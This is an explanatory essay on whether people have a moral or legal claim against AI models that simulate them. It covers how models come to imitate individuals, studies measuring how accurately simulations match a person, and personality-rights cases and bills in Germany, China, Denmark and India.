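# Do People Have a Claim Against Being Simulated Inside AI Models?

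## What it means for an AI model to simulate a person

AI models can now imitate how a particular person writes, gives advice or plays chess. The people imitated include philosophers, politicians, athletes and former lovers, and often nobody asked their permission. Courts and legislatures have long dealt with the unauthorized use of a person's name, face or voice. Imitation of how a person talks and judges is less familiar, and it is unsettled whether that person has a right to object and, if so, to which part of the process.

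Researchers in China built a chatbot to answer questions as the psychologist Martin Seligman would. Seligman, an American known for his work on happiness and well-being, did not know about it at first. When he found out, he was impressed and gave it to family and friends to try. There have been other such chatbots. POLITICO's *Rise of the AI psychbots*, a podcast episode about the reporter Mohar Chatterjee's work on AI replicas of living psychologists, covers experiments "from Beijing to Venice Beach" and the lack of any policy on digital consent.

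Seligman's good humor makes his case harder to judge. The people who built the chatbot could not have counted on it, and what they did to him would have been the same if he had been appalled. Other targets have less reason to be pleased. In 2024 Don Beyer, a US congressman, declined to join an October debate with his election rivals, so one of them, Bentley Hensel, made a chatbot to take his place. GZERO Media's *DonBot is ready to debate* reports that Hensel did so without Beyer's permission and planned to stream the event online. Private people can be targets too. *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating* (Zhang, 2026) reports that young people in China have been making AI copies of their ex-partners that imitate their tone and catchphrases.

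### How a language model comes to imitate someone

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The software samples one token, adds it to the text and repeats. To make the model imitate Seligman, someone has to change the text or the weights.

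Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. At each step, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. This can enable a model to imitate a person even if nobody intended it to. Suppose the text includes a transcript of an interview with Seligman. The model will predict his answers better if its weights capture what he tends to say and how he says it. It can also learn about him from reviews of his books, textbook chapters and attacks by his critics. After enough of this training, a general chatbot can imitate Seligman passably on request, but it has little information about people who have left few public traces.

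Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a far smaller set of text, such as one person's emails, essays or transcripts, until the weights have shifted toward that person's tone and preferences. A team including the philosophers Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett agreed in advance. The terms were that no third party would get access to the replica and that it would not outlive him (Karpus and Strasser, *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, 2025). He died in 2024, and the team deleted the replica.

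Prompting changes the text a model is given without changing its weights. The operator pastes in a description of the person, or a few hundred of their messages, and adds an instruction to reply as they would. Retrieval-augmented generation automates the pasting by searching a store of the person's documents for each new question and giving the model the relevant passages. Prompting takes no technical skill, and it suits private targets. Someone who misses an ex-partner may well have years of saved chats with them, even though the ex-partner has probably never given an interview.

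*Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) explains that builders can combine these methods, using fine-tuning to supply the manner and retrieval to supply the facts. Neither method supplies information that no one wrote down. The paper's example is a model of Derek Parfit, a philosopher who was also a keen photographer. If a user asks where Parfit most liked to take pictures and the answer is not in the model's material, the model will either report that or guess from general information about people. The guess will still be in Parfit's voice. Measurements of how often such guesses are right have so far given mixed results.

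The method also determines whether anyone can later remove the simulation. A prompt's owner can delete it. Fine-tuned weights can also be deleted, as Dennett's were, without changing the original model. But pretraining spreads whatever the model has learned about Seligman across the same weights that it uses to write French or fix a spreadsheet, so there is no separate Seligman file to delete.

### Four things a person might object to

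Someone who says "I don't want an AI to simulate me" could mean any of four things, and a person could have a claim against one but not the others.

The earliest point at which a person might have a claim is when a developer trains a model on their data. Suppose a developer copies Seligman's books and papers into the pretraining text along with the work of millions of other authors. Quite possibly nobody at the company has thought about him. If he has a claim at this point, the developer owes him something, such as asking permission, paying him, or leaving his work out, even if nobody ever imitates him.

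Training can also leave a model with a latent capacity to simulate someone. A general chatbot could have the capacity to answer as Seligman even if no user has asked it to, or if it refuses when asked. This capacity is not quite an act, but keeping or distributing a model that has it is. The capacity also doesn't correspond neatly to the training data. A developer could remove every word Seligman wrote and still train the model on thousands of pages about him, while a stranger's three forum posts may be included and leave no usable capacity to simulate that person. A rule about training data would therefore not settle what a model may be able to do.

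Building a dedicated simulation involves singling out a particular person. The researchers in China chose Seligman, gathered material and configured a system to answer as him. If he had a claim against that, they breached it before any user typed a question. His later pleasure at the result could excuse the breach without undoing it.

The last act is running the simulation or publishing what it produces. For example, a stranger asks the virtual Seligman about a failing marriage and receives advice that the real one never gave. The audience matters a great deal, since a researcher testing a chatbot alone is doing something rather different from a candidate streaming one to voters. A claim that covered only this act would have let the Chinese team build and keep their virtual Seligman, as long as they didn't run it until he agreed. Dennett's terms covered both building and running, since he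 agreed to let the simulation be built but not to let third parties use it.

Building a simulation of a person and running it used to be clearly separate stages, but easy prompting has blurred them. Anyone can now type a single line telling a general chatbot to answer as Martin Seligman. The user runs a simulation but builds almost nothing, because the model already has the latent capacity to imitate him. A duty that fell only on people who build dedicated simulations would not cover this case. A duty concerning latent capacity would cover it, but would fall on the developer of every general model, even though the great majority of users never ask for an impersonation.

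### Mimetic models and their neighbors

*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) gives the most useful definition of such systems. It defines a mimetic model as an algorithm that is trained on data from a specific individual in some domain and designed to predict and simulate what that individual would do in new situations in that domain. Such a model is targeted, because it simulates one person rather than people in general. It is also generative, because it produces behavior that the person never produced, and interactive, because it responds to other people or its surroundings. A chess program that has learned from one grandmaster's games and can play a new opponent in that grandmaster's style has all three features. Chess models of individual players already exist, and with a moderate number of games they are accurate enough to tell one player from another.

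The definition involves four roles. In the Seligman case, Seligman is the target and the research team is the creator. The operator is whoever runs the chatbot, presumably the same team at first. The interactors are the people who consult it or, in other settings, only watch it. One person can hold several roles. Someone who trains a model on their own email to answer it for them is target, creator and operator at once, and most of the worry about consent disappears. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) instead folds the creator into the operator and gives spectators their own role. The older division works better for the question of claims, because the person who builds a simulation and the person who runs it may be strangers and may owe the target different things.

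The 2022 definition is slightly too narrow. Read strictly, "trained on" excludes a simulation that someone makes with a prompt, but it can hardly matter to a woman whose ex-boyfriend has made a chatbot of her whether her messages changed the model's weights or were in the prompt. A simulation of a person is better defined as a model producing new behavior meant to match what a particular real person would say or do. The words "meant to" exclude a general model that merely has the capacity to simulate someone, though McIlroy-Young and colleagues already saw that general systems might become the foundation for mimetic ones. They also include inaccurate simulations, because otherwise the target of a crude and insulting one could not even state a complaint.

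A simulation of Seligman produces first-person sentences that he never spoke and that no one else has put their name to. This distinguishes it from older practices that look similar, such as quotation and description. A quotation repeats what Seligman did say, and a reader can check it against the source. A description is about him but in someone else's voice. If a colleague writes that Seligman would probably suggest a gratitude exercise, everyone can see that the sentence is the colleague's, and the colleague is answerable for it.

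Prediction is harder to distinguish from simulation. A forecast that a judge will vote to reverse is a statement about the judge, and nothing acts in the judge's place. But as McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out, anyone who has a simulation can make a forecast by running it and observing the result. Some simulations are built for this purpose. The systems that Olteanu and colleagues collect include models of individual US Supreme Court justices, built to predict their decisions. A film recommender clearly only predicts, since it estimates what a viewer will enjoy and never behaves as that viewer toward anyone else.

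A deepfake is a realistic fabricated image or video of a person. It copies the person's appearance, sometimes from just one photograph, and usually shows one fixed performance. A simulation can hold an hour-long conversation without having a face. The two are easy to combine by having a mimetic model write the lines that a deepfake speaks, and a deepfake that can respond to what people say is already a kind of simulation.

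An invented character doesn't imitate any real person, so nobody has a claim against its being simulated. Composite characters are a borderline case. Meta ran an AI account called "Grandpa Brian" whose life story combined the lives of real African American elders, and any one of those elders would struggle to say that the account imitated him. Fiction about real people comes closer to simulating a particular person. Obituaries of Mark Felt, the secret source in the Watergate scandal, credited him with the phrase "Follow the money", which a screenwriter had written for the film version of him. The screenwriter chose that one line, but a chatbot of Felt could keep producing such lines without anyone choosing them.

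The terminology is inconsistent, and some terms imply a position in the debate. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, treat "digital duplicate" as another name for an AI simulation of an individual mind. Olteanu and colleagues use the much broader term "AI automaton", which includes systems that imitate groups, fictional people or humans in general. Karpus and Strasser call the Dennett chatbot a "digital replica", but American bills and statutes use that term for a realistic computer-made copy of a voice or visual likeness, which excludes text-only chatbots.

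The term "digital twin" has spread furthest. Social scientists use it for a model that holds rich data about one survey respondent, as Toubia, Guevara and colleagues (2025) do. The term comes from engineering, where a twin has to mirror a physical system and continuously take in data from it. Annoni and colleagues note that a car's dashboard meets this test and that a static three-dimensional model, however exact, fails it. They think the label misleads when people apply it to a person. A "twin" could be something whose output resembles the person's, something that also shares the person's memories and acts as one coherent agent, or something that has the person's experiences as well. They think current systems are none of these. Their view is well supported for the two stronger readings. Their evidence on the weakest comes largely from the Dennett chatbot, which ran on a model now several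 generations old and whose results Karpus and Strasser read more favorably.

A rival term is "AI SIM", short for AI Simulation of an Individual Mind. Annoni and colleagues object that it also implies more psychology than the systems have. *From AI SIM to AI Twinning* (Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen, 2026) instead proposes a scale from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. Plain "simulation" is useful because it describes what the builder is trying to do without implying that it worked.

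### What a claim is

A claim is a right of one person that puts a duty on another. If Seligman has a claim against the building of a chatbot of himself, then the team in China had a duty to him not to build it, or not to build it without asking. Lawyers have used the word in this narrow sense since the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, because "right" alone covers too many different things. Courts enforce legal claims, but a moral claim can exist even if no court would enforce it. Part of the dispute over simulation is whether the law should recognize a moral claim that people already have.

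A person can have an interest in something without having a claim to it. Seligman has an interest in good reviews, since his life goes a little better when he gets them, but reviewers don't owe him praise. He surely also has an interest in what a chatbot tells people under his name. Anyone who wants to turn that interest into a claim must argue that a particular party is bound to protect it, and specify what that party must do or refrain from doing. Many complaints about AI imitation plausibly show that a person would mind being imitated, but don't establish who owed that person what.

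Other considerations can outweigh a claim. Suppose Congressman Beyer had a claim against DonBot. Voters also have a stake in hearing an incumbent's positions tested before an election, and one might conclude that this justified Hensel in going ahead. Hensel would have needed no justification if Beyer had no claim, and could have built the chatbot as a joke. Even if Beyer's claim was outweighed, Hensel may still have owed him something, such as a clear label on the chatbot or a chance to correct it.

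The target's claim does not depend on whether a very detailed simulation could have interests of its own. Seligman can object to a chatbot with no inner life, just as he could object to a forged letter. Annoni and colleagues think current language models are almost certainly not conscious. Karpus and Strasser, working from Parfit's theory of personal identity, leave open the possibility that something digital could one day carry on part of a person. If a simulation did have interests, they would be separate from the target's and might conflict with them. The team that deleted Dennett's replica was keeping a promise to Dennett, but if the replica had had an interest in continuing to exist, the team would have had to consider that too.

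## How closely models can simulate a particular person

A simulation can resemble a person in what it answers or in how it sounds, and a model that is good at one may be poor at the other. Researchers have mostly tested the answers with surveys, because they can ask the person and the model the same questions and compare the replies. They have tested the voice by asking readers to judge imitations.

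### Answers after a two-hour interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known test in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives, work, health, money and politics. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' circumstances and opinions. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later. The first version of the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a 2026 revision, the team reran everything on Claude Opus 5.5.

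The team collected a second round of answers because people are inconsistent. On average, participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers. It would be odd to expect a simulation to match people better than they match themselves, so the team divides the share of answers the model matches by the share the person repeats, and calls the result normalized accuracy. If the model matches 66.4% of a person's answers and she repeats 80% of them, her simulation scores 66.4 / 80 = 0.83. A score of 1 would mean that the model matches her as well as she matches herself. The model in this example is right about two times in three, not 83% of the time as the score might suggest.

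GPT-4o scored 0.83 with the interviews and 0.86 when the prompt also included the person's other survey answers. Opus 5.5 scored 0.88 and 0.92. Much of each score does not depend on the interview, since GPT-4o scored 0.71 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.77 when given only the person's age, gender, race and political leanings. Compared with those demographic scores, the interview added 0.12 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for Opus 5.5, and the interview and survey together added 0.15 for both models. An earlier version of the paper reported a demographic score of 0.74 for GPT-4o, which made the interview's gain only 0.09, but the team corrected that score because it came from a run that used a different set of background facts.

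The extra 0.15 is a large share of the 0.23 that Opus 5.5 could have gained before it matched people as well as they match themselves. In raw percentages, random guessing gets 35% of the answers right. Giving everyone the most common answer gets 59.3%, and Opus 5.5 does hardly better with demographics alone, at 60.4%. With the interview it gets 69.4%, and with the interview and survey 72.8%. People's own consistency is about 20 points above the score from giving everyone the most common answer, and the best-informed simulation covers about two thirds of that distance.

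Part of the gain comes from finding answers in the interview transcript. The average transcript states the answer to about a tenth of the survey questions outright, and states or implies it for about 41%. One participant mentioned 17 years on disability, which settles whether she has a supervisor at work. Another described herself as very liberal on almost everything, so the model could guess her view of the death penalty. Where the transcript gave no clear basis for an answer, the model still did 5 points better with the interview than with demographics.

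The simulations did much worse at predicting what people do with money. Participants played five economic games for real stakes. In one, they decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Neither interviews nor surveys improved the predictions, and no prompted simulation came closer to people's choices than the sample average did.

A simulation also doesn't need a full two-hour interview. When the team deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy has improved slowly with newer models. In a test using the same prompt and 50 of the participants, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 70%, 5 points higher than GPT-4o, and GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, came within about two points of Sol. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before then.

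### Knowing the person or knowing the question

Toubia and colleagues' public data set, Twin-2K-500, at first seemed to confirm these results. It contains answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions, and models given a person's record scored 0.88 on held-out questions, again relative to the person's own consistency. For a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. The studies measured 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part. The main model tested was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025.

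Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close the model's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, answering 6 when the person said 5 scores 0.833. GPT-4.1 scored 0.748 with a person's full record, 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, and 0.734 with no personal information at all. Random answers scored 0.629. The full record helped more in predicting which people would give higher answers than others, but the correlation between the simulations' answers and the people's still averaged only 0.20, against about 0.15 with demographics. Peng and colleagues compare 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence.

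How can a simulation score 0.88 and still hardly know one person from another? Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, answer this by splitting each answer in two:

answer = average human answer to the question + this person's deviation from it

Suppose people rate jazz from 0 to 100, the average is 55, and one woman gives it 90. A model that predicts 55 for everybody will miss her deviation of +35 and still look accurate, because most people are near 55. Ahn and colleagues therefore subtract the average from both the real and the predicted answers, then square the correlation between the two sets of deviations. A perfect simulation would score 100%. Across four data sets, the models scored between 1.8% and 10.8%. On ordinary accuracy, giving everyone the average human answer beat the model in all four. This comparison isn't quite fair, since the average comes from other people's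 answers to the same question, which someone simulating one person usually won't have, but it does show that a high accuracy score proves little about how well a model simulates a particular person.

People's deviations are mostly stable, but the simulations missed most of that stable part. Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, which makes it possible to separate stable differences from noise that no model could predict. About 39% of the variation in deviations was noise. Another 6% came from people's general tendency to answer high or low, and the remaining 55% was stable and specific to the question, such as a lasting taste for jazz or dislike of cilantro. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it.

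When Ahn and colleagues matched each GPT-4.1 prediction to the wrong participant, the score fell from 4.4% to almost nothing, so the model had picked up something about each person. But an ordinary statistical regression trained on other participants' answers extracted two to three times as much from the same records.

The main results came from GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B and the now very old GPT-3. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also tested on the data from the 19 studies, did no better than GPT-4.1. The tests didn't include models from late 2026, and the revised interview study gives some reason not to extend the results to them. In that study, Opus 5.5 beat the most common answer by 13.5 points when it had both interview and survey.

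The newer model is only one possible reason. What the model knew about the person also bore more directly on what it had to answer. Several results suggest that this matters a great deal:

- In Twin-2K-500, the model recovered far more of the question-specific part on ten questions about government policy than on the 29 others, where it recovered next to nothing.
- Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, used a long-running German household survey and gave open-weight models, which anyone can download, up to the whole of a person's other answers. The best correlation was 0.59, from Qwen 3, three times the figure from the 19 studies.
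- Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 the histories of Dutch panel members and asked about subjects from a different set of questionnaires. Exact matches rose from 48% with no personal data to at most 54%.
- Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, had the small model GPT-5.4-nano predict whether 30 people would buy various products. It was right 57% of the time with their full survey records and 62% with a short profile drawn from seven relevant questions. The people themselves gave the same answer twice 85% of the time.

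How accurately a model simulates a person can vary by topic. A chatbot built from Martin Seligman's books may be quite reliable about what he would say on gratitude exercises but close to guessing on tariffs.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could simulate private people from the posts of 125 Facebook users, typically under a thousand words per user. They had models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user. The posts improved accuracy for some traits and some models, but not consistently. The models were least accurate for unusual people. On openness to experience, GPT-4 was off by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for the most open quarter of users and by about 1.1 for the least open quarter.

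The study appeared in November 2026 but tested GPT-4, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which were all years old and mostly small. Di Cursi and colleagues expect that newer models may do better. Park and colleagues used a current model with a full interview and survey, and got a correlation of 0.86 with people's personality scores, compared with 0.73 from demographics. None of these experiments tested what a current model could do with years of an ex-partner's messages.

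### Imitating how someone writes

A good survey score doesn't show that a simulation could pass for its target. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for research on AI copies of personalities, points out that the interview study compares recorded answers. The study doesn't test the simulation in live conversation, let alone with people who know the target well.

The Dennett chatbot came somewhat closer to that test. Its makers put ten philosophical questions to Daniel Dennett and had their fine-tuned GPT-3 answer each one four times. Experts on his work then saw all five answers to each question and tried to pick his. They were right about half the time, compared with the fifth expected from guessing, and otherwise mistook a machine's answer for his. GPT-3 is an old model, so newer ones may imitate him more closely.

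Models have since become much better at imitating literary style when fine-tuned. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon reported the main experiment in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They asked both AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared the passages without knowing which was which. When the models worked from a prompt alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. After the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages, and the odds of their choosing the AI passage as truer to the author's style were about eight to one. Fine-tuning the model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

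The experiment compared the AI with other imitators, not with the authors themselves, so it doesn't show that readers would mistake the output for an author's own writing, or that the author would have written such a passage. The Dennett test has a similar limit. An expert who picks the model's paragraph has found it Dennett-like, but that doesn't show Dennett would have agreed with it.

A person's voice may well be easier to simulate than their views. An author's books are full of their sentence rhythms and favorite words, but a model has to infer any view the author never wrote down. The survey studies and the writing studies used different people and different models, so nobody has shown this directly. If voice is easier, a simulation can sound very much like someone while being unreliable about what that person thinks, and listeners will tend to judge its accuracy about the person's views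 by how much it sounds like them.

### Why the target has a stake either way

One might expect targets to worry only about good simulations, or only about bad ones. They have reason to worry about both.

An accurate simulation exposes more about a person than their messages do, because it can also answer questions that nobody asked them. In the interview study, people talking for two hours directly answered only 2% of the survey's questions on political attitudes and voting, but they said enough for 26% to be answered either directly or by inference. They knew they were talking to researchers and had agreed to it. Someone who chatted with a partner for years about dinner and holidays may have revealed just as much without agreeing to be studied.

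How serious this is depends on how sure the operator can be of the answers. If a simulation gets 73% of answers right, the operator can't tell which 27% are wrong, so any one answer is a guess, and it may be only slightly better than a guess based on the person's age and political party. But the operator can ask hundreds of questions with no extra effort, and many people, such as a jealous ex-partner, will act on a guess.

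An inaccurate simulation misrepresents its target by attributing to them thoughts they don't have. The errors tend to lean toward the average or the stereotype. Jia and colleagues got their worst results for people with rare patterns of answers. Park and colleagues compared simulations with both the real person and a prediction from demographics. Simulations built from a short self-description agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 points, while those built from interview and survey data agreed more with the person, by 3.6. More data helps, but with little data, a simulation is likely to show a conservative who opposes the death penalty as supporting it. Simulations most misrepresent the people who differ most from others like them, and those people may care most about the difference.

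Better models therefore won't solve the problem, because as simulations become more accurate, the people simulated have less reason to complain of misrepresentation and more reason to complain of exposure. A claim that covered only false portrayal wouldn't help Seligman if his chatbot really does answer as he would, and one that covered only the revealing of private facts wouldn't help Congressman Beyer if DonBot got his positions wrong. The remedies differ too. A label warning that the chatbot may be wrong helps Beyer somewhat, but it doesn't help a woman whose simulation has correctly told her ex-partner why she left.

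The errors in simulations may give people some protection. If everyone knows that simulations are often wrong, the person simulated can deny whatever one says, including the parts that are true. Such a denial is more believable to an audience that understands the technology than to one that has just heard a familiar voice use familiar phrases. A convincing denial may also require people to reveal something they wanted to keep private, such as their actual religious beliefs when a chatbot has misstated them.

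## Personality rights and the protection of identity

Civil-law countries, which base their law on comprehensive codes, treat a person's name, face and voice as parts of the person. Using them without permission can wrong that person even if nobody makes money from it and nobody's reputation suffers. Legislators and judges developed these personality rights for newspapers, photographs and advertisements, and courts have begun applying them to AI.

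### Germany's general right of personality

German statutes had protected a person's name since 1900 and their image since 1907, but no statute protected identity as a whole. In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, filled this gap by recognizing a general right of personality. A lawyer for Hjalmar Schacht, Hitler's former economics minister, had sent a newspaper a demand for a correction. The paper printed a shortened version among its readers' letters, as if the lawyer had written in to give his own opinion. The court derived the new right from Article 1 of the postwar constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable, and Article 2, which guarantees the free development of one's personality. It reasoned that people's words express their personality, so people should decide whether and in what form their words reach the public.

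Later cases dealt with words the person never said, which are what a simulation produces. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, because a weekly paper had printed an invented interview with her. In 1980 it held that attributing invented statements to someone can violate their personality right even if the statements aren't defamatory. Erhard Eppler, the politician who brought that case, lost, but the principle has lasted. If someone published a chatbot's answers as Martin Seligman's own, he would have much the same complaint as Soraya. Clearly labeling the answers as a chatbot's would weaken his complaint, since readers would no longer think the words were his.

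The right also covers a person's voice and, to some extent, manner. In 1989 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled against a radio advertisement that imitated the voice and delivery of Heinz Erhardt, a comedian who had died ten years earlier. In 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis in German, for using an AI voice that sounded like his in two videos.

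German courts weigh the person's interest against competing interests, such as freedom of the press or of art, so not every unwelcome use is a violation. Their rulings on novels about real people show how difficult this weighing can be.

### The AI companion and the cloned voice

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, devotes one of its seven books to personality rights. These include rights to name, portrait, reputation and privacy, as well as other interests that arise from personal freedom and dignity. The code also extends its rules on portraits to voices. In its account of a face-swapping case, WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, summarizes the portrait rules as forbidding anyone to make, use or disclose a portrait without consent, so they apply even before a portrait is published.

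The Chinese case closest to simulation concerned a bookkeeping app whose users could create an "AI companion" to chat with as they recorded their spending. Many of them chose the same public figure, surnamed He, and gave the companion his name and picture. They could also decide what relationship they had with it and what it called them. American Legal Blogger (2026) reports that the company recommended the virtual He to other users and offered a "training" feature that made talking to the companion feel more like talking to the real man. He had not consented, and he sued in the Beijing Internet Court.

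The court found that the company had infringed his rights to his name and portrait and his general personality right. The general right matters most for simulation. The companion combined his name, his image and an imitation of his personality, and users could invent a relationship with him. The court saw this as a matter of his freedom and dignity as well as the use of his name and pictures.

According to China Justice Observer, the court held the company liable as a provider of the content, even though users had uploaded the pictures and the lines. A platform that merely stores what users upload can often avoid liability. But the court found that the app's design and algorithms had encouraged and organized the uploading, and that its core functions depended on the uploads, so the company was not a neutral technical service.

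This reasoning clearly covers a service that invites users to build celebrity companions and then promotes the popular ones. It less clearly covers the developer of a general chatbot when one user tells it in a single line to answer as He, because that developer supplies the ability to imitate him but hasn't organized anything around him. The case also predates ChatGPT, and the companion relied on material from users, not on a model that had learned how He talks. A current chatbot would give users a much stronger sense of dealing with him, so the court's point about dignity would seem to apply with more force.

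In April 2024 the same court ruled on a cloned voice. A voice actor surnamed Yin had discovered her voice in audiobooks she had never recorded. A media company had made recordings of her and passed them to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech product. Shine's *Voice actor compensated US$34,000 in China's first AI infringement case* reports that an app then sold the voice as "Moxiaoxuan". Yin sued five companies. The court held that owning the recordings did not entitle the media company to let others make an AI version of her voice.

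The test was whether the general public, or the public "within a certain scope", could recognize her from the voice's timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. The public could recognize her, so the false name didn't help the defendants. According to WIPO, the media company and the software company had to pay her 250,000 yuan, about $34,500. The software company and the app's operator had to apologize, but the operator owed no damages because it was not at fault. Neither side appealed, and CIPLawyer's *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024) notes that the ruling is final.

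A portrait claim can also fail because the person is no longer recognizable. Two months later, the court considered an app that let users put their own faces into videos of other people. Global Times' *Beijing court rules 'face-swapping' app infringed on personal information* (2024) reports that one of those people sued, and the court found that the app had infringed her rights over her personal information but not her right to her portrait. Her face was gone from the finished video, and what remained, such as her makeup, hairstyle and costume, could be separated from her in a way that a face cannot. By contrast, *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026) reports that an actress won after two companies put her face onto a character in a short drama.

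China's Supreme People's Court has designated both the companion ruling and the voice ruling as "typical" cases, according to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*. Chinese judgments don't bind later courts as American precedents do, but other judges look to typical cases for guidance.

### Denmark's bill and India's court orders

Denmark's law on deepfakes is not yet in force. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on October 8, 2026, and hoped it would take effect at the New Year. Two earlier dates have passed. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) gave March 31 as the expected start date, and the government's earlier draft gave July 1.

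That draft, the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), would require a person's consent before anyone could make available to the public a realistic digital imitation of their appearance, voice, movements or other physical characteristics. "Realistic" means that people could confuse the imitation with the real person, so a version with neon green skin and pink eyes would probably be allowed. The protection would cover everyone, including foreigners and people who have been dead for up to 50 years, and it would apply whether or not the imitator made money or meant any harm. There would be no criminal penalty. The person imitated could sue for compensation, but the main purpose is to give people a clear legal basis for making platforms take imitations down.

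The draft exempts satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers someone's rights or essential interests. The October bill keeps this exemption, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

Most of the simulations people now make would fall outside the draft. A chatbot that only writes text copies no physical characteristic, and an imitation for private use is not available to the public. Even a video would probably be lawful if it clearly stated that it was an imitation, because the ministry thinks such a label normally removes the risk of confusion. Stampe's experience suggests that a label does not remove every objection. Someone turned a photo from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak, and she told B.T. that she found it very intrusive even if it said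 "satire" at the end.

Existing Danish criminal law may offer more protection against imitation in text. It punishes anyone who uses information about another person, such as their name, to impersonate them improperly. An operator who passed a chatbot off as a particular real person might well break that rule, even without imitating that person's face or voice.

Critics also object to putting the new protection in copyright law. Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright scholar, called it the wrong legal framework. Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 26*, a question to the minister from the Danish parliament's culture committee, took up his point that copyright exists to help people share and exploit creative work through licenses and payment, while the bill is supposed to stop sharing. European personality rights have traditionally been defensive and non-transferable. Under the draft, consent to an imitation and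 the right to keep using it could pass to others by agreement. Transferability may suit an actor with a good lawyer better than a teenager who accepts an app's terms of service.

High Courts in India, a common-law country, have described identity more broadly than the Danish draft does. In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred a group of defendants from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and other aspects of his persona, including with AI. The case also involved his catchphrase "jhakaas" (roughly "awesome"). In 2024 the same court issued an order for the actor Jackie Shroff in a dispute that involved an unlicensed AI chatbot using his persona. Two months later the Bombay High Court protected the singer Arijit Singh against AI tools that cloned his voice, and the protection covered his vocal technique, mannerisms and manner of singing.

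These orders come closest to protecting a person's manner in its own right, but they are weak authority for it. The judges issued them as temporary orders at the start of a case, largely without hearing the other side, and the lists of protected attributes closely followed what the celebrities had asked for. All three men were also famous enough for their personas to be worth money, so an unknown person whose ex-partner has copied her could not easily rely on the same reasoning.

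### The argument for protecting manner and judgment

One can argue for a broader right as follows. The law protects people's names, faces and voices because these express who they are. How people talk and how they judge things also express who they are, probably more than their names do. So the law should protect manner of speech and patterns of judgment too.

The argument starts from a doubtful account of why the law protects names and faces. Parents choose a name before they know anything about the child's character, and many Germans are called Thomas Müller. People don't choose their faces either. Names and faces are good for identifying people, and the legal tests concern identification. The Beijing court asked whether listeners could recognize Yin, and the test in the Danish draft is whether viewers could confuse the imitation with the real person. If the law protects names and faces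 because they identify people, it should protect a way of talking only when people can recognize the speaker from it.

Identification can't be the whole reason, though. A passport number identifies its holder better than any name, but nobody thinks of it as part of the holder's personality. Soraya objected to a false account of her marriage being published as her own words, and He's complaint was partly about strangers acting out a relationship with him. It seems that names, faces and voices connect an act to a particular person, and that the act is wrong because of what it does to that person. On this view, the law has no reason to treat a name as the only possible connection, since a sufficiently distinctive way of talking could also connect an act to a person.

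It is easier to accept that manner and judgment express who someone is, and the survey research on digital twins suggests that people have lasting patterns of judgment of their own. But it doesn't follow that they should control every use of those patterns. A woman's neighbor is free to plant the same roses she does, even if her garden expresses her personality better than her voice does.

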